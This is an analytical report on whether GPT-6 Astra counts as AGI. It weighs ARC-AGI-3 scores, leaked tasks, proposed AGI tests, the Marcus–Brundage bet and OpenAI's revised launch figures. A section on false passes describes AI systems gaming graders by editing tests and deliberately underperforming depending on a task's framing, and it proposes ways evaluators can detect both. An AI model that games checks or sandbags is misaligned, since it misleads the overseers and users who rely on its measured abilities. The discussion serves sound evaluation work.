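In September ARC Prize began to report both figures. In March it had planned to use no special harness for official scores, so it changed the rules after seeing results, but it did so openly and kept the old measure. The budget is less satisfactory, because ARC Prize's published testing policy limits each run to $10,000 and all 12 Astra runs cost more. The best run cost about $342 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

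### Leaked tasks

Earlier versions of the benchmark show how leakage can happen even when the test itself stays secret. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 used puzzles with static coloured grids, which models received as grids of numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving one, although nobody had told it the colour code or mentioned ARC. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues couldn't determine how much this helped it, or whether Google had included the material on purpose.

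If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, a developer can raise a model's score on them even if they never leak. The developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the answers, then train on the correct solutions.

To guard against this, ARC Prize has made only 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games public, and the private ones use mostly different rules. It also has companies agree not to keep any data from the 55 semi-private games. It never sends a further 55 games to an outside company's model, and uses them only for a competition in which systems run offline.

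ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage, but it has given conflicting accounts of what to expect. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper's description. It's difficult to say what gap would be suspicious without knowing which set is harder. Once a model scores 99.9% on the semi-private games, it can't do noticeably better on the public ones, so the gap is no longer useful for detecting leakage.

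There is no direct evidence that leaks explain Astra's result. OpenAI could still have trained the model on many similar games, which would be hard for an outsider to detect. ARC Prize's academic panel, which includes Melanie Mitchell, reviews the testing policy but not each result. An outside check of the training data would be more informative than another look at the scores.

### What a perfect score means

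With the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated. This is strong evidence that the best systems can explore a small, unfamiliar world and work out its rules and aim with less trial and error than most people. Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, and it says it was wrong about the leading models.

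GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on 55 games, but by the 3/n rule it could still fail about 5% of games drawn from the same source.

The games themselves are a more important limit. The same action always has the same effect, every level has a definite end, and nothing changes while the player thinks. The median attempt by a person took 7.4 minutes. Success is therefore weak evidence that a system can do work that has unclear aims, relies on unreliable information or involves other people. ARC Prize had said at launch that a saturated score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI.

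Much cheaper systems are catching up too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without internet access, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tests ideas with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Unlike the models on the official leaderboard, it was designed for these puzzles, so its score is evidence that it is becoming easier to build systems for these games, and weaker evidence of general ability.

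Chollet says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Near-perfect scores on one benchmark can't establish this, because someone may later invent another such task. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If those tasks are also hard for most people, failing them won't show that an AI falls short of AGI by Chollet's standard.

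### Tests for what the puzzles leave out

An eight-minute game cannot show whether a system learns over weeks. To test that, a tester could teach the system the procedures of an invented company, correct its mistakes, and return a month later with unannounced problems. New employees would take the same test for comparison. The system could keep notes, as people do, but nobody could edit them or retrain the model during the month. The tester should also check whether later lessons have made the system worse at applying earlier ones. This test would be slow, but it would measure the ability to store long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero under the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues.

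In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which is based on unfamiliar remote work. A judge designs a job lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with regular feedback. The AI or a skilled professional does the job through a computer with a web browser and video calls. The AI passes if it works as well as the professional. Nobody learns in advance what the job will be, so developers can't tune a model to it.

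Ng's test covers much that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, including language, other people and changing instructions. But its verdict depends on the judge. One judge might choose bookkeeping and another calming angry customers, and the same system could pass the first and fail the second. Judges could reduce this problem by drawing occupations at random from a published list and scoring the work without knowing who did it. They would also need to test many jobs. By the 3/n rule, establishing a failure rate below 5% would take 60 passes in a row, or 180 days of judging at three days each.

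The coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, adds vision, touch and movement. When Adams and colleagues included it in their 2012 roadmap, a robot that could pass would probably have been able to do many other things. That inference is weaker now that companies train robots specifically for household chores. An examiner could restore some of the test's value by keeping the chore secret until the robot is in the kitchen. Failure is also hard to interpret, since the robot may have understood the task but lacked the dexterity to do it. The examiner could check by having a person operate the same robot by remote control, since the person's success would show that the hardware was adequate.

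Demis Hassabis has proposed testing a system's capacity for invention by giving it only the knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The developer would have to train a new model entirely on old texts, because current models' training data already includes the theory. Much less text survives from before 1911 than current models are trained on, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. The answer could also leak through a modern preface in a scanned book, or through leading questions from an examiner who knows the theory.

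Passing this test would be extraordinary, even with the head start that Einstein's earlier work provides. By 1911 he had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, yet nearly every physicist of the time failed to find general relativity. The test is therefore useful for judging whether AI can make great discoveries, but far too strict as a requirement for general competence.

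### False passes and false failures

| Problem | Effect on the score | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked tasks | Too high | The system knows details nobody gave it | New private tasks of a different kind |
| Only easily scored tasks | Too high | Strong scores, poor results in open-ended work | Add work that people judge |
| Gaming the grader | Too high | The system "solves" impossible tasks | Read the records of successful runs |
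| Settings chosen afterwards | Too high | Only the best run appears | Fix the settings first and publish all runs |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Results change with the stated purpose | Give the same tasks under several descriptions |
| Poor prompt or harness | Too low | A small change brings a large gain | Let the developer prepare on public tasks, then allow no changes |

If Wei's verifier's law is roughly right, a benchmark of easily scored tasks will make a system look more general than it is. The same objection applies to ARC-AGI-3, since a program can check exactly when a player has won.

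Gaming the grader means getting the marks without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. This can change a ranking. Suppose one system solves 60% of tasks and cheats successfully on half of the others. A grader that misses the cheating will score it at 80% and rank it above an honest system that solves 70%. A tester can measure how often a system cheats by including tasks that have no solution, since any pass on those is either cheating or a fault in the grader.

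Underperformance is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary failure. In a general test, the tester could use OpenAI's method of describing matched tasks in different ways, by presenting some as an exam and others as a customer's request. If the results differ, the tester should report both, since the higher result is closer to what the system can do and the lower may be closer to what its users will get.

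## A worked judgement on the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of that weekend, OpenAI's president and the head of its main chip supplier had both said AGI was here. Neither had chosen a standard first, so anyone judging the claim has to choose standards and then look for evidence.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a hedged version of the claim at a press briefing. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left readers to decide whether the model qualified, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*,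 recorded before the launch, he was vaguer about the model and thought the previous one, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). It was his second such declaration of the year, and he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

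Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted on 10 September. The Next Web reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but doesn't quote him using it. The phrase wouldn't settle much, because it leaves open which humans it means and what a system must be smarter at. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised both questions with ACS. Brockman came closest to a criterion when he suggested that computer use could mark the start of the AGI era (Fortune, 2026), but he didn't say how well a system would have to use a computer.

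### The claim against each standard

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950, and found that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several of them. The table below makes the same comparison for a wider set of standards and adds a verdict. A standard counts as met only if the evidence comes from Astra itself, except for the standard in the last row, which earlier models had already met.

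| Standard | Threshold | Evidence available | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Converses as a person would | Earlier GPT models only | Untested |
| Lovelace Test | Creates something its designers can't account for | Earlier GPT models only | Untested |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | None, only a score | Nobody can compute it | Untested |
| Nilsson's employment test | Can learn most paid jobs | No trial across jobs | Untested |
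| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Scattered work tests, no GDPval result | Untested |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | High scores, few human comparisons | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten domains | No published profile | Untested |
| Burnell and colleagues | Above the median person on ten faculties | Test unfinished | Untested |
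| Chollet | Nobody can invent tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI | One saturated benchmark | Untested |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Human efficiency in unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Met with the adapter |
| Coffee test | Makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No robot trial | Untested |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Matches a professional at a surprise job lasting days | No trial | Untested |
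| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Discussed below | Not met |
| Forrester, stage one | Learns, collaborates and builds tools under supervision | Forrester's own assessment | Met, barely |
| Agüera y Arcas | Takes on an open-ended range of tasks | Language models since 2023 | Met before Astra |

"Untested" covers very different cases. Astra would probably pass the imitation game, but it would probably fail the Hendrycks test, which requires full marks for storing long-term memories. Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. OpenAI launched Astra with an experimental feature that keeps searchable notes through long programming sessions. This helps, but keeping notes within one job falls far short of remembering a colleague's preferences for a year.

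The charter row is the most frustrating, because OpenAI's GDPval comes close to testing it, but Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a working programmer, found no GDPval result for Astra in either the launch announcement or the longer safety document. The independent evidence is mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, rated Astra about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office projects. But TNW reports that Astra scored roughly 80 points below Sol on another of the firm's tests, which weights tasks by their economic importance. A gap of that size means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 61% of the time.

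In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general index, Sol scored 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If overall ability made Astra AGI, Sol would qualify too, and Fable 5.1 would have a better claim than either. Astra's large gains were in particular areas, such as unfamiliar games, computer use and mathematics.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

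Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, answered Huang by pointing to a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Both agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but not ten completely separate systems.

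The published evidence on Astra is as follows:

1. Follow a new film, including the jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers. OpenAI's launch results include nothing like this. Untested.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about motives and conflicts that go beyond the literal text. Astra scored 96.3% or more at finding particular passages in texts longer than most novels. Finding a passage is much easier than explaining why a character lied in it. Untested.
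3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing anything. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. That test measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, and an obituary writer can look things up, so it is a warning more than a result. Untested.
4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence for small games that wait for the player to move. It says little about fast games in three dimensions. Partly shown.
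5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. The legal software company Harvey praised Astra's caution with unsupported assumptions, but OpenAI chose the quotation for its announcement. Untested.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Astra completed 63.9% of OpenAI's internal database migration tasks and 57.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0. These tasks are hard, but a system with that record isn't reliable in the sense the bet requires. Not met.
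7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help. Untested.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms. Untested.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, when the best earlier bound was 240. It also improved a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood in part for more than 80 years. These are real advances, but hardly new paradigms. Not met.
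10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, a much harder job than most papers would be. A later clarification asks for 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, and nobody has reported running that exact test. Met in substance.

That makes one task met, one partly shown, two not met and six untested. With two failures, Astra would have to pass every other task to reach eight, including the book and the screenplay. This judgement covers Astra in September 2026 and doesn't settle the bet, which has another year to run. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

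Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The arithmetic supports this, since a system that passed only the first six tasks and the tenth would have seven, and would still need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, which very few people could produce. Marcus and Brundage said that success would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that failure would be strong evidence against it. Failing to follow an ordinary film would count against Astra far more than failing to write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

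### Why informed people still disagree

The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark produced the most quoted score, called Astra "meaningful progress" but declined to call it AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence was lacking. This is the most cautious position and the easiest to defend, since the foundation had tested only one kind of ability.

Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is an odd one to make against a claim of *human-level* ability, because a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do, only faster, would pass most of the standards in the table. The second matters more because it concerns something people have and Astra, in his experience, doesn't, though it would be stronger with a way to test for it.

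Joscha Bach objects to the resources involved, including an internet's worth of text and a great deal of computing power for even the simplest query. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 only partly answer this objection. It learned most of the games in fewer moves than people did, but it had already trained on far more text than any person has read. Whether that disqualifies it depends on whether intelligence is defined by what a system can do or by how little it needs to do it, which a benchmark score can't settle.

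Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks Huang's date is too late. He judges generality by breadth alone, and by that standard it arrived with language models years ago. Defining AGI this way makes the term much less useful, because it puts Astra in the same category as chatbots that could barely add.

Forrester says that AGI is here but "just barely competent". It deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, before it knew the result. It found that Astra could build tools and learn within a single session, but that its collaboration was limited to clarifying a user's goals. However, the first stage in Forrester's criteria requires only that a system act effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" meant.

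Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His test is close to Chollet's standard, and has the advantage that parents of eight-year-olds can try it themselves.

### Evidence from the wrong system

Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. This long-open problem asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. The problem is now solved, but not by Astra. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal OpenAI model produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified.

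The proof therefore counts towards the tenth of Marcus and Brundage's tasks but not the ninth. It is good evidence about what OpenAI can build. But if we pool it with Astra's other results, we describe a system that nobody could use in September. A company could own one model that proves theorems, another that writes novels and a third that drives a robot, and still have no general system.

The AGI Society drew this distinction clearly, but it made a milder form of the same mistake when it entered "prior GPT evidence" in its own table for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A new model usually keeps the old one's abilities, but not always. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than Sol at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

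Forrester also seems to have pooled results. It credits Astra with writing its own software libraries mid-game, and mentions this alongside the 62.7% from the standard harness. ARC Prize describes Astra running custom code in a separate harness, PRO-LONG, which gave it a protected space for programming. If Astra wrote the libraries there, Forrester's verdict draws on three different set-ups.

### Scores that changed after launch

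The published numbers also moved. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered scores, which TNW summarises:

| Score | Change | Effect on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2% | Wider, then restored |
| Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% to 78%, then 83% | Wider |
| Sol on recent software exploits | 5.5% to 11.5% | Narrower |
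| Two Anthropic scores on a health test | Up | Narrower |

Three of the five changes made Astra look less impressive beside its rivals or its predecessor, so by this count TNW is wrong that the pattern runs mostly one way. The Sol figure has a different problem because it came from a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, agreed that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford called this "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many questions its hallucination test contained. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference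 between 2% and 4.2% is due to chance. On a test of 500 questions, those rates would mean 10 and 21 errors.

No row in the table depends on any of the five scores, so the verdicts don't change. Still, anyone who cites a launch score should save a dated copy of the page. Chen suggests that companies say what changed when they revise a figure, which would take them very little effort.

### What depended on the word

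For seven years, "AGI" was a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from there. The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a quite different definition, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

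A profit threshold is easier to check than a mental ability, but it measures commercial success instead of ability. A very popular system might pass even if it couldn't learn, and a brilliant one would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early, because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached it, according to Fortune (2025). The October 2025 agreement gave a panel of experts the job of verifying AGI and made less depend on the result. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then, but would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

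That arrangement lasted six months, and the panel never had to judge anything. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and it no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

Brockman spoke 129 days later, in September. If he had formally declared AGI under the October terms, experts would have had to examine the declaration, and Microsoft could have lost valuable rights. By September, he could make the claim without those consequences. He told reporters that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant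 marketing term".

The claim can still be valuable as marketing. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public in June. These financial interests are a good reason to want independent evidence, though they don't make the claim false.

OpenAI did act on a different label. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, meaning roughly that it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and restricted the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Unlike "AGI", the "critical" label had a written threshold and consequences attached to it.

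### Whether newer systems change the verdicts

By the end of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had all beaten September's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 or come within a few points of it. These results make the ARC-AGI-3 row more secure, since Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% even with the standard harness. They also weaken any claim to AGI that rests on that row, because the same reasoning would imply that three companies now have AGI.

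The charter row is still untested. But a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should have had a decent chance of meeting the standard in Hong's trial at Epoch AI, and neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Fable 5.2 met it.

A team of Fable 5.2 agents wrote the complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the evidence for the tenth task is now about as strong as it can be without the 20-paper test. Whether AI systems have done the ninth is now arguable. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm with very little human direction, though few people would compare the result to a Nobel Prize. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is easily important enough, but Alpöge chose the approach, and the bet requires "little or no human involvement". A generous judge might count one of these results. The newest systems would then have done two of the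 ten tasks, with most of the others still untested, so that row stays at "not met".

A panel could fill several of the gaps in a few weeks by showing each system a film on the day it opens, giving it a novel published that week and looking up every case in its legal briefs. The results would be better evidence of ordinary competence than another perfect score on a saturated benchmark.
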